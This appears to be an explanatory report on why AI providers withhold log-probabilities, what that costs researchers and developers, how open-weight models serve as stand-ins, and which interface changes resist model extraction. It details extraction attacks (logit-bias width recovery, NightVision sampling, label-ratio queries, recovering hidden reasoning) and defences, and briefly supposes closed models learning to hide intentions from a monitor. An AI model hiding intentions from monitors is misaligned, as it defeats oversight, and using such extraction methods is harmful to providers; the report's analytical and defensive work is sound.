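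The Decisions API restores one of the main commercial uses of log-probabilities. Box, which stores documents for businesses, uses the API to classify insurance certificates and sends the less certain cases to human reviewers. But OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes the service as built with GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, so a developer can't use it to find out how confident GPT-6.2 Astra is. A probability for a yes-or-no question also doesn't help with scoring a sentence or testing for memorised text.

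Microsoft also still offers log-probabilities for several speech recognition models, as a way to judge a model's confidence in its transcript. OpenAI plans to shut down the main models of this kind in its own service in February 2027, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

### Stated reasons and guesses

OpenAI has given little explanation for the restrictions on reasoning models. Neither the guide to GPT-6.2 nor the release note for GPT-6 Astra gives a reason. The error message from earlier models said only that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

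OpenAI may withhold log-probabilities to protect its models from being copied. Its newest and most expensive models, which competitors would most want to distil, return no log-probabilities, while GPT-6 Luna apparently still does. However, the same pattern would appear if OpenAI didn't support log-probabilities during reasoning, because the strongest models are also the ones that always reason.

Another possible reason is that OpenAI wants to hide its models' reasoning, which fits the timing better. Log-probabilities disappeared with o1-preview, came back when GPT-5.1 allowed users to turn reasoning off, and disappeared again with GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't allow this. Returning values for the reasoning tokens would expose that reasoning. Microsoft warns customers that trying to extract raw reasoning may break its usage policy and lead to suspension. OpenAI could still return values for the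 visible answer alone, but an inverter like the one Morris and colleagues trained might recover some of the hidden reasoning from them. Nobody has shown that this works with a top-20 list.

The hidden-reasoning explanation doesn't fit every case. A user replying in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reported that OpenAI also withheld log-probabilities from a chat version of GPT-5 that did not reason. The user guessed that OpenAI had been running a separate calculation to keep its special tokens out of the published values, and had decided to stop. Engineering burden is a plausible factor. A 1,000-token reply with top-20 lists contains 20,000 extra values, and the server errors in GPT-5.2 and its successors suggest that OpenAI was not maintaining the feature carefully.

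Log-probabilities are less informative after a chain of reasoning, so OpenAI may also have seen little reason to support them in its reasoning models. It removed temperature and top-p at the same time, which fits this explanation because it looks like a general decision to stop users from adjusting how reasoning models sample. The removal also fits the copying explanation, because a user can estimate hidden probabilities with fewer samples at a high temperature. The evidence supports extraction as the reason for the change in March 2024, but it doesn't settle why OpenAI restricted its reasoning models.

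### Effects on research

The best evidence on how restricted access affects research predates most of these changes. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 papers to see what kinds of access safety researchers had used, and interviewed 12 researchers about what they needed. They listed log-probabilities as one of many forms of access, along with fine-tuning, activations and information about training data.

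Limited access led researchers to drop some projects. Studies of behaviour that appears only in the most capable models were affected most, because researchers couldn't use smaller open models that don't show the behaviour. When researchers didn't know how a company had built or trained a model, they could report that it had an ability but struggled to explain why.

Bucknall and Trager also found that the ability to send prompts and read replies was enough for many evaluations. This supports the view that withholding log-probabilities does limited harm, at least to work that measures what a model does. But researchers choose methods that the available interfaces allow, so heavy use of sampling in published papers may partly reflect a lack of alternatives. Published papers also leave out abandoned projects, which is why the interviews matter. The researchers interviewed expected that evaluations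 of later models would need more than observed behaviour, and Bucknall and Trager included output logits in their proposal for a research interface.

In their more recent experiment, Kumar and colleagues could test 27 methods of estimating uncertainty on open-weight models but only eight on the closed ones. Access to log-probabilities alone would not have let them use all the missing methods, because some needed activations or attention weights. Of the eight, asking the model for its confidence worked best for Gemini on one difficult set of screenshots, while another method worked best for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. A developer who changes provider therefore has to repeat the comparison.

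Companies can reduce these costs by giving selected researchers free or cheaper access. With support from the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined such programmes at six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*. Some companies offered subsidised use of their interfaces. But the companies chose who took part, so they could favour research that matched their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Harrington and Vermeulen also questioned whether the selection processes were well staffed and transparent enough to earn researchers' trust.

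When providers withhold log-probabilities, subsidies help only with research that can be done from a model's text output. A linguist can use free credits to sample the model repeatedly, but not to get the probability of a chosen sentence.

### A budget for 10,000 items

Suppose a researcher wants a confidence score for each of 10,000 questions. Each question takes 500 tokens of input, and each reply takes 200 tokens of output, including any hidden reasoning, which providers bill as output. The GPT-6.1 Sol model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so one call costs

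500 × $0.000002 + 200 × $0.00001 = $0.003

If log-probabilities were available, the researcher could make one call per question and read the score from the reply. Otherwise, the researcher could sample each question 10 or 20 times and count how often the answers agree. The table uses OpenAI's standard prices, including the $10 and $50 per million tokens listed in *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | One call per question | 10 samples per question | 20 samples per question |
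|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $1.50 | $15 | $30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $30 | $300 | $600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $150 | $1,500 | $3,000 |

GPT-6 Sol costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol for ordinary requests and apparently still returns log-probabilities with reasoning off. A researcher willing to use the older model could therefore pay $30 for what would cost $600 to estimate, less precisely, by sampling the newer one.

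The comparison changes if the questions require reasoning. In one of Microsoft's sample replies, GPT-5 used 2,919 output tokens, including 1,792 of hidden reasoning. At 3,000 output tokens per reply, 20 samples for each of the 10,000 questions would cost $6,200 on GPT-6.1 Sol. But the researcher would probably need samples for such questions even if log-probabilities were available, so withholding log-probabilities accounts for only part of that cost.

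Discounts can lower these figures. OpenAI charges 40% less for GPT-6 Luna if the customer can wait up to eight hours, which would reduce the $30 to $18. Caching the repeated prompt lowers the price of input, but input is only a third of the cost in this example. For yes-or-no questions, the Decisions API is cheaper than any entry in the table. According to Willison, it costs 10 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output, so the 10,000 questions would cost 50 cents.

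Sampling becomes unaffordable for rare events. Measuring a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% takes 100 million replies. At the same length per reply, these would cost $15,000 on GPT-6 Luna, $300,000 on GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.5 million on GPT-6 Astra.

### Who pays

Withholding log-probabilities barely affects the providers' own staff, who can compute them from their model's weights. An outsider with a text-only interface could not afford to repeat Jones and colleagues' main experiment on rare harmful replies from Claude models, so the public has to rely more heavily on Anthropic's account of its own models.

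A well-funded laboratory can usually pay for sampling, since even $3,000 is small compared with a researcher's salary. It can also run open-weight models on its own processors, and it may have the contacts to negotiate special access. It mainly loses research that more money wouldn't make possible, such as surprisal studies of the strongest closed models.

For small developers, the cost recurs with every customer request. The developer who started *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* had used log-probabilities to judge answers drawn from retrieved documents, and lost them when moving from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. With the token counts used above, a similar service handling a million questions a month on GPT-6.1 Sol would pay $3,000. Replacing log-probabilities with ten samples per question would raise that monthly bill to $30,000, which few small businesses would pay.

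Asking the model to list candidate answers with probabilities would cost much less, but the developer would still have to collect labelled examples, set new thresholds and check them again after each model update. A large company can spread this work over many products, while a small one may have only one engineer to do it. Undocumented changes add to the work, because the engineer first has to find out whether an error is a bug, a new policy or a mistake in the company's own program.

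Students may have to pay for sampling themselves. OpenAI offers up to $500 a month in API credits, which would cover most of the $600 run on GPT-6.1 Sol, but only to some ChatGPT Pro and Business subscribers. New accounts start with lower usage limits, which rise as the customer buys more credits, so a first large experiment may take longer.

A provider could also mistake a large sampling run for distillation. Twenty samples for each of 10,000 questions make 200,000 requests, many of them identical. Harrington and Vermeulen found that companies enforcing their rules could suspend researchers who were testing models, and that few companies had an adequate way to appeal. An established laboratory can probably reach someone at the company to resolve the problem, but a student may lose the account.

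A student with $30 can run the experiment on GPT-6 Luna, but the results would apply only to OpenAI's cheapest model. To study how the most capable models behave, the student would need about $3,000 for the same number of samples from GPT-6 Astra.

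## Open-weight models as stand-ins for closed models

A linguist who needs the probability of a chosen sentence can download an open-weight model and compute it, even if no closed model returns it. Researchers use open models as stand-ins in two ways. Some study an open model and assume that closed models behave similarly. This works only if the models are alike in the relevant way. Others give an open model the question a closed model answered, or the text it wrote, and use the open model's probabilities to estimate something about that text, such as whether it is correct. This only requires the probabilities to be informative about the text, which researchers can check with labelled examples.

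### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues argue that missing data is only one of three problems for research on models that take in text and return only text. Another, versioning, is that a provider can change a model without changing its name, or retire it. The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can repeat the test on those versions of GPT-3.5, because both have been withdrawn.

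The credit-assignment problem arises because a commercial service may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to its language model. If the service gets a sum right, an outsider can't tell whether the model or the calculator did the arithmetic. The information-restriction problem is that the service leaves out data a study needs, such as the probabilities of alternative answers.

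Returning log-probabilities would reduce the information-restriction problem. It would also help researchers notice a new version, as log-probability tracking does, but it wouldn't restore the old version or separate the model from the software around it. The table shows which goals Michaelov and colleagues think each kind of model can support.

| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
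| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also isolate the model from the rest of the service | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from inputs and outputs | Only if the provider also supplies the missing information | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes |

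### A general claim and a claim about one product

Open models are well suited to testing the claim that instruction tuning makes language models overconfident, because a researcher can compare the same model before and after tuning and read its probabilities directly. With GPT-4, outsiders had to rely on a chart that OpenAI published. But open models are not a random sample of language models. They come from a limited number of developers and don't include the most capable models. Even among open models, the claim holds only for most families, since Müller and colleagues found that Mistral's models were an exception.

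Suppose the claim is that GPT-6 Astra is overconfident about medicine. Results from open models could make this more or less plausible, but only a test of GPT-6 Astra could establish it. The credit-assignment problem matters less here, because patients and doctors use the whole service and don't care which component made a mistake. The versioning problem remains, so the result would apply only to the service as it was on the day of the test. A text-only test could measure how often the service states high confidence in a wrong answer, but not whether the model's token probabilities were also too high.

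### Do rankings of uncertainty methods carry over?

Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation with ARGUS, their benchmark of agents that click on parts of a screen. They applied 27 methods for predicting a wrong click to four open-weight agents, and the eight methods that need only text to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ranked the methods by AUROC for each model on each of the same four datasets, then used rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

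| Rankings compared | Methods | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of open-weight combinations | 27 | 0.705 |
| Same open model, different datasets | 27 | 0.79 |
| Different open models, same dataset | 27 | 0.69 |
| Different open models, same dataset | 8 | 0.62 |
| An open model and a closed one, same dataset | 8 | 0.08 |
| All pairs of closed combinations | 8 | 0.13 |

Comparing 0.705 with 0.08 somewhat overstates the difference, because 0.705 is based on more methods and includes comparisons of a model with itself. The fairest comparison is between 0.62 and 0.08, since both are based on the same eight methods and only on comparisons of different models on the same dataset. The smaller set of methods therefore explains little of the drop from 0.705 to 0.08.

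The low correlation doesn't necessarily reflect a general difference between open and closed models, since rankings for the closed models also agreed poorly with one another. Rankings for the open agents may agree partly because the agents are related. Two are Qwen2.5-VL models, UI-TARS is a fine-tuned version of the smaller one, and POINTS-GUI builds on Qwen3.

The estimate of 0.08 is also imprecise. It averages 12 comparisons, all with the larger Qwen model, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.37. Individual correlations ranged from 0.88 for Claude on one dataset to −0.76 for GPT-5.4 on another. The test format may have added to the scatter, because the closed models had one attempt and no tools. GPT-5.4 got 37% of clicks right on a dataset where it reaches 85% with tools.

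Still, a developer who assumed that the ranking would carry over could choose a much worse method. On the easiest dataset, semantic entropy was the best of the eight methods for the larger Qwen model, with an AUROC of 0.73. For Gemini it scored 0.56, while asking the model to state its confidence scored 0.97. Kumar and colleagues recommend ranking the methods again on labelled examples from the model the developer will use.

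ARGUS compares the usefulness of methods, so it doesn't show whether an open model's probabilities resemble a closed model's.

### Agreement on answers and on reasons

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared probabilities directly, using closed models that still returned them. They put 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages to 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For each question they computed the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. They then measured each sentence's influence by removing it and recording how much that difference changed.

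The researchers measured agreement between models by r², the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a straight-line fit to another's. For the median pair of an open and a closed model, r² was 0.67 for the answers and 0.40 for the effects of removing sentences. For pairs of open models, the figures were 0.65 and 0.40, so closed models were about as similar to open models on this task as open models were to each other. But two models could agree on an answer and depend on different sentences to reach it. When the researchers removed single words, the median r² for the effects was only 0.17 across all the models.

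Much of the agreement on answers also came from both models getting easy distinctions right. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the median r² fell to 0.50. Similar answers from two models are therefore only weak evidence that one model explains the other.

Similar internal measurements are also not enough to justify applying an explanation of one model to another. The open models' attention patterns, which describe how much weight a model gives to each part of the text, agreed closely (median r² of 0.90 when averaged over the network), but they explained almost none of the variation in how much each sentence mattered.

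Stand-ins worked better in cases that a researcher can recognise in advance. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the one-third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for chance. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

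Checking a stand-in this way requires log-probabilities from the closed model. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither returned them. When a provider withholds log-probabilities, researchers have more reason to use a stand-in but lose one of the best ways to check whether it is a good one.

### Borrowing another model's confidence

A developer can use an open-weight model to look for a closed model's errors without having to explain the closed model. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) gave Llama 2 70B the same multiple-choice questions as the closed models. They used the probability of Llama's own choice as the confidence score for the closed model's answer. The table shows averages over 12 datasets.

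| Model that answered | Accuracy | AUROC, its stated confidence | AUROC, Llama's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Claude v1.3 | 65.5% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The method scores the closed model's answer using the probability that the open model gives its own answer, even when the two answers differ. If GPT-4 answers "Canberra" and Llama gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9, GPT-4's correct answer receives a score of 0.9, even though Llama's answer is wrong. The method works because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. GPT-4's right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.39 with those of Llama 2 70B but only 0.19 with those of the 13-billion-parameter version, which was a worse stand-in.

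Llama's probabilities became less informative as the answering model got better. For GPT-4, they were barely better than stated confidence, but combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.70. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions, so even a tiny contribution from Llama helped by breaking ties. Adding repeated samples of GPT-4's stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.74.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, score the answer itself. They give a second model the question and the first model's answer, then use the second model's probabilities to compute the answer's perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose the question is when the United States entered the Second World War, and the first model's answer is "1942". If the second model gives that token a probability of 0.02, the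 answer's perplexity is 50. If it gives "1941" a probability of 0.8, that answer's perplexity would be 1.25. This method can expose an error that the first model makes with complete confidence, as long as the second model doesn't make the same error.

In tests on pairs of open models with up to 8 billion parameters, the second model's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 on MMLU, compared with 0.59 for the first model's token entropy. But on trivia questions without a supporting text, the first model's entropy did slightly better, with 0.78 against 0.75. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy, the second model's perplexity scored 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's entropy scored 0.85.

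In every pair Gorbett and Jana tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. An open model used to check the best closed models would usually be less accurate than they are, and Gorbett and Jana didn't test that case. Hayes and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to check larger ones, and it failed, which suggests that a weaker model does this poorly without extra training.

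The much higher scores of Hayes and colleagues' Pinocchio estimator show that training helps, but the choice of training examples matters because an estimator trained on one kind of model's mistakes may not detect another's. When they trained Pinocchio on answers from only four strong models, its average AUROC on 11 unfamiliar models was 0.65. Adding answers from GPT-5-mini raised this to 0.78, and adding two more models raised it to 0.81.

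Subject matter can also limit transfer. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) trained small classifiers on Qwen3's internal signals to judge factual claims written by Gemma 3 12B. Four classifiers using signals from Qwen3-4B had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.76 on biographies like those in their training data, but averaged 0.54 to 0.62 on other material, including books, cities and films.

Stand-ins do better when the task depends mainly on the input text. *Sightline* (2026) uses signals from inside a model to trace which parts of an application's input affect the output. Across 12 pairs of open models, the stand-in's results on the other model's recorded calls were within about four points of the results that model got on its own calls. With Qwen3-8B as the stand-in, the results were also at least 14 points better than those from string matching. The models treated as closed were also open, so the result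 may not extend to much stronger models.

### Detecting machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text already depend on stand-ins, because their users usually don't know which model, if any, wrote a text. The simplest detector scores the text with an open model and flags it if the average log-probability is high, since models tend to write words to which other models also assign high probability. DetectGPT refines this method by making small changes to the text and checking whether its log-probability falls, as it tends to for machine-written text. Binoculars compares the scores of two closely related models.

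*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) also uses a pair of models, one before instruction tuning and one after:

score = log P(text | tuned model) − log P(text | base model)

If the tuned model assigns a passage a log-probability of −120 and the base model assigns it −150, the score is the difference, 30, which suggests that an assistant wrote it. A human passage might get −180 from the tuned model and −178 from the base model, for a score of −2. With two Llama models of only about 1 billion parameters, this method averaged 91.8% on the DetectRL benchmark, compared with 87.7% for Binoculars and 77.5% for plain log-likelihood.

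The open model can differ a good deal from the one that wrote the text. Chen and Khisti (2025), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, address this mismatch by comparing how surprisal rises and falls through a passage with collections of human and machine-written text. Specialised writing also causes problems because, as *DivScore* (2025) points out, detectors assume the scoring model knows the field, and it may not. Paraphrasing weakens many detectors too, and *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) notes that results depend on the length of the text and the scoring model.

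Log-probabilities from closed models would probably improve detection of machine-generated text only modestly. The user would need prompt scoring from every model that might have generated the text, and would have to guess the prompt. Paraphrasing would still make detection harder.

### Capability, hardware and post-training

The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match earlier frontier scores, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), whose publisher promotes open models, reports a lag of about four months and estimates that closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. The gap also varies by skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months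 behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3, the leading open model in cybersecurity, performed at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

A lag of a few months between closed and open models is a serious problem for research on behaviour that has only just appeared, though it hardly matters for a study of grammar or calibration. If closed models first became able to hide their intentions from a monitor this autumn, for example, researchers could not study that ability in an open model at the level of last spring's closed models.

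In practice, the gap is usually wider than these figures suggest, because researchers can't always run the best open model. Gorbett and Jana used no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with agents built mostly on Qwen2.5. Kumar and colleagues had 48-gigabyte processors, but the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model take up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Even after they compressed the weights to 4 bits and split the model in two, one dataset took nearly seven hours, compared with about half an hour for the 7-billion-parameter version. Using the closed models on one dataset cost an estimated $11 to $86.

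Hosting companies make large open models cheaper to use. Michaelov and colleagues mention one such company that returns log-probabilities. They also mention two publicly supported services, in the United States and Europe, that give researchers free access to the internals of widely used models. But if a host serves an altered copy of a model, the versioning problem returns. Some of the Llama hosts that Gao and colleagues tested may have done this.

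Post-training can make equally capable models behave differently. On one dataset in ARGUS, fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model for screen tasks reduced the average AUROC of the token-probability methods by 0.08, nearly as much as switching to the larger Qwen model did. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.54 for the specialised open agents, 0.60 for the general ones and 0.68 for the closed models. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both instruction tuning and greater capability may contribute to this pattern.

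Post-training seems to matter less when the stand-in is used only to identify hard questions. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B were about equally good at providing confidence estimates for other models' answers.

### The case for studying open models

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that researchers should use an open-weight model whenever they can, and that reviewers may reject a paper that uses a closed one without addressing the resulting problems. A downloaded model stays the same, so others can repeat the experiment years later. Researchers can run it without hidden instructions or filters and see the probability of every token. These are strong reasons to prefer open models for studying how language models work, even if every provider started returning top-20 lists again.

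Michaelov and colleagues address the objection that only closed models have the most advanced abilities. They argue that reported performance alone doesn't justify using a closed model, because an unreliable measurement of a better model may teach researchers little. This argument is persuasive for most comparisons between models but less so for safety, where a single instance of a closed model helping with a dangerous task shows that it can. Michaelov and colleagues accept such instances as evidence. They also recommend studying closed models when the question is how widely used products affect people.

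Withholding closed models' log-probabilities does little harm to the general study of language models, because researchers can do much of that work better on open models. It mainly hinders research on particular closed models, such as measuring their calibration, estimating how often they misbehave, or checking whether findings from open models apply to them.

Even with open weights, researchers need a model's training data to find out whether that data caused a behaviour or included the test questions. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Michaelov and colleagues point to Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as models whose developers have published the training data and code along with the weights.

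## Interfaces that reveal less

A provider can also change its interface to make extraction more expensive while preserving some uses of log-probabilities. Most proposed changes protect the model's width and last layer, but few do much against distillation, which needs only the model's text output.

### Restricting logit bias

The 2024 attacks on OpenAI's models combined logit bias with log-probabilities, so the narrowest fix is to reject requests that use both. Customers could still ban a word in one request and read a confidence score in another, but could no longer use a bias to lift a rare label into the top-k list. Carlini and colleagues compare this fix to OpenAI's 2023 rule against combining log-probabilities with "echo", a setting that returned the prompt and so allowed prompt scoring.

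The rule does not prevent the slower attack, described earlier, that uses only logit bias. Attackers can speed it up by adjusting many tokens at once. Under simplifying assumptions, Carlini and colleagues' best version needs only about one more request per logit than the theoretical minimum. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the cost of an attack may not protect a provider, because whoever first maps a model's output space can publish the map, and everyone else then needs far fewer requests.

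Removing logit bias stops both versions of the attack, but developers lose a tool they use to keep replies to a required format or to imitate fine-tuning. A block-list, which lets users ban tokens but not otherwise adjust their probabilities, preserves some of these uses. Carlini and colleagues expect a block-list to prevent their attack, but that depends on when the service calculates log-probabilities. If the service calculates them after removing the banned tokens, a ban raises the other tokens' log-probabilities and so reveals the banned token's probability, as a bias of −1 did in the earlier example.

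The service should therefore report log-probabilities computed before the ban is applied, as OpenAI has done for logit bias since March 2024. But if the interface always includes the sampled token's original log-probability, a user who can force any token with a large bias could still read the values for the whole vocabulary, one token per request.

### Shorter lists and sampled tokens

In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how far apart two full distributions can be if both fit the same top-k list. With ordinary log-probabilities, the maximum distance equals the probability missing from the list. For a small Qwen3 model that they had trained on mathematics, this averaged 0.176 with a top-20 list. If the interface returns only the tokens' scores relative to one another, the user doesn't know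 how much probability is missing, and the average rises to 0.908.

A provider could therefore hide more by reporting only that *Canberra*'s log-probability is 1 higher than *Sydney*'s. A classifier that rescales its labels' probabilities would still work. But a user who wanted a confidence score couldn't tell whether *Canberra* had a probability of 0.7 or 0.07.

Nie and colleagues also tested how much ability a student model could copy. Their original model answered 44.6% of questions correctly on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, up from 4.0% before its extra training. Students recovered 12% of this gain when trained on its top-k lists, 56% when trained on full distributions, and 96% when trained on its written solutions. The first two groups were trained on probabilities only for set prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what a list would add to written solutions. The results suggest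 that shortening the list blocks a weak method of copying but doesn't prevent the strongest, which is training on written solutions.

Shorter lists may also make training text harder to extract, though the simulations by Liu and colleagues described earlier probably overestimate the benefit. Liu and colleagues mention a more direct defence: interrupting a reply when it starts to match protected text, without changing the log-probabilities of other replies.

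Returning only the sampled token's log-probability still provides a confidence score for each reply, but it breaks classifiers and graders that compare several candidates. It also doesn't fully hide the model's width. NightVision, the attack by Ellis and colleagues, samples at temperature 2 so that rare tokens appear more often. For one of its prompts, the 100 most likely tokens had 68% of the probability at temperature 1 and only 14% at temperature 2. Capping the temperature at 1 would make the attack even more expensive.

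NightVision sends each of 20,000 prompts up to a million times, so a limit on identical requests would probably stop it in its present form. The same limit would stop a safety researcher from sampling one prompt a million times to measure a rare failure.

### Rounding and noise

Small errors in the returned values don't hide a model's width. Carlini and colleagues recovered the same width from LLaMA 7B with 16-, 8- and 4-bit weights. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, added a constant to half of Mistral 7B's logits, with a different half for each prompt. The width was obvious when the constant was 0.1, still visible at 0.5 and no longer visible at 1.

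Rounding log-probabilities to one decimal place changes each by at most 0.05, so it would probably not hide the model's width. It should stop the test that infers the model's numerical precision, because that test depends on exact fractions. But rounding would also turn every probability above about 0.95 into 1, so a developer could no longer set a threshold at 0.99.

Larger random noise works only if the attacker can't remove it. Boyle and colleagues describe several schemes that fail:

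- If the service draws new noise for each request, the attacker can repeat the request and average the results. In their tests, this began to defeat the noise at about 40 repeats.
- If the noise is the same for every prompt, it shifts all the outputs together and leaves their dimension essentially unchanged.
- If the service sorts the noise to preserve the order of the tokens, the sorted noise itself reveals the width.
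- Multiplying each prompt's logits by a random factor harms the model's replies but not the attack.

Boyle and colleagues calculate the noise from the model's hidden state with a secret key. The same prompt then always gets the same noise, so an attacker can't remove it by repeating the prompt and averaging the results. This could fail on a commercial service, where the hidden state may vary slightly between identical requests. The keyed function gives completely different noise if even one digit changes, so the attacker could again average the noise out. Calculating the noise from the text of the prompt, which they mention as an alternative, avoids this problem.

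Two versions of keyed noise hid the model's width from every attack tested. The first adds noise to a quarter of the logits. The second also multiplies each prompt's logits by a random factor between 1 and 4 and pushes negative values towards zero, which helps keep the most likely tokens in order.

| Version of Mistral 7B | MMLU accuracy | Top-50 tokens unchanged | Share of probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
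| Original | 57.8% | 100% | 0 |
| Noise only | 55.3% | 85% | 0.14 |
| Rescaling and noise | 56.6% | 94% | 0.50 |

Boyle and colleagues recommend the second version because it reduces accuracy only slightly. But it is the worse choice for anyone who uses log-probabilities, because it moves half of the probability to different tokens and its random factor changes with every prompt. Two leading tokens whose logits differ by 1 could have odds of 2.7 to 1 for one prompt and 55 to 1 for another, so no single temperature can recalibrate the scores. The provider could distort only the values it returns and leave the text alone, but the values would still be misleading.

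*Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) proposes a more targeted change. The attack it describes looks for tokens about which the model is uncertain, and the defence disguises them by changing the returned logits, leaving most other values as they were. But a developer checking a reply for doubtful names or dates would want to find those same uncertain tokens. The defence also assumes that the provider knows the attacker's threshold, and the paper concedes that an attacker could estimate the probabilities in another way.

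### Query limits and monitoring

The width attack needs values for more tokens than the model's width, so a provider could limit how many tokens' values it reveals for each prompt. If each request returns the top 5 tokens, hiding a width of 4,096 would mean allowing at most about 819 requests with logit bias per prompt, a limit few ordinary customers would reach.

Carlini and colleagues list several drawbacks of limiting requests per prompt. The limit can't depend on the model's width, or it would reveal that width. The service has to keep a record of every prompt, and because attackers can open many accounts, it has to count requests from all customers together. Counting them together creates a privacy risk and would let one customer use up the allowance for a common prompt such as "N/A".

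Providers can instead monitor queries for suspicious patterns. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors on distillation attacks that use only text. Two recognised an attack that generates its questions from templates and follow-ups. When the attacker drew from a fixed collection of ordinary questions, the traffic was largely indistinguishable from normal use.

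They also tested methods that alter the model's replies to make them less useful for training. ADS weakened the template attack but had little effect on simpler imitation. Trace Rewriting reduced the student models' performance more consistently, but only modestly. Neither method requires a provider to hide log-probabilities, but neither is strong enough to replace other protections.

Stricter limits on the number of replies may not help much either. In the same benchmark, students that simply imitated the replies were about as accurate with 100 replies as with 10,000. But the students started as capable chat models, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how much they learned from the replies.

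### Changing the final layer

A provider can make the model look wider than it is without changing the interface. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's last layer and fed them random numbers, which raised its apparent width from 768 to 1,024. The change hardly affects the model's replies. But the real directions remain in the outputs, and an attacker could probably remove the random numbers by averaging if they change with each request.

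A more thorough change is to split the last layer in two, with a nonlinear step between the two parts. The middle has to be wider than the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require more than 10 billion extra weights. Finlayson and colleagues instead suggest architectures that don't restrict outputs to a low-dimensional space. These would fully prevent their attack, but the provider would have to train a new model, and customers would lose the signature that lets them identify a model from its outputs.

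### A classifier with four labels

A provider could also offer a service for one task instead of general access to log-probabilities. Suppose a shop sorts messages into *billing*, *delivery*, *returns* and *other*, each a single token. For one message, the model gives these labels probabilities of 0.42, 0.21, 0.05 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.30 goes to other tokens. From the sampled token's log-probability, the shop would learn the probability of at most one label, and a short top-k list might leave out *returns* or *other*.

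A service that returned the labels' relative probabilities would give 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03, which is enough to set thresholds. It should also report the labels' total probability, 0.70, so that the shop can check how likely the model is to reply with a label.

If the four labels are fixed, repeated requests reveal almost nothing about the model's design. Each new message adds a column to the attacker's matrix, but the matrix never has more than four rows, and finding the model's width takes thousands of rows. The shop could still train its own classifier on the results, which would copy the model's ability at this one task.

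If users can choose any labels, this protection disappears. An attacker could send the same message repeatedly, keeping *billing* as one label and replacing the other three each time. Each request would give the ratios of three more tokens to *billing*, so about 33,000 requests would cover a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, compared with 25,000 through the interface that OpenAI changed in 2024. The attacker could then calculate the probabilities from the ratios, because all the probabilities add up to 1. Finding a width of 4,096 would take nearly 6 million requests, assuming the attacker collects ratios for about 4,200 tokens on each of 4,200 messages.

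Rounding to whole percentages would not prevent this, because the service rescales the labels' probabilities before it reports them. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.00002 and 0.00001 would appear as 67% and 33%. The provider could also refuse to answer if the labels' combined probability is below 1%. An attacker who included *billing* to pass this check would see the rare tokens as 0%. Classifiers would lose little, but a linguist couldn't use the service to compare two unlikely words.

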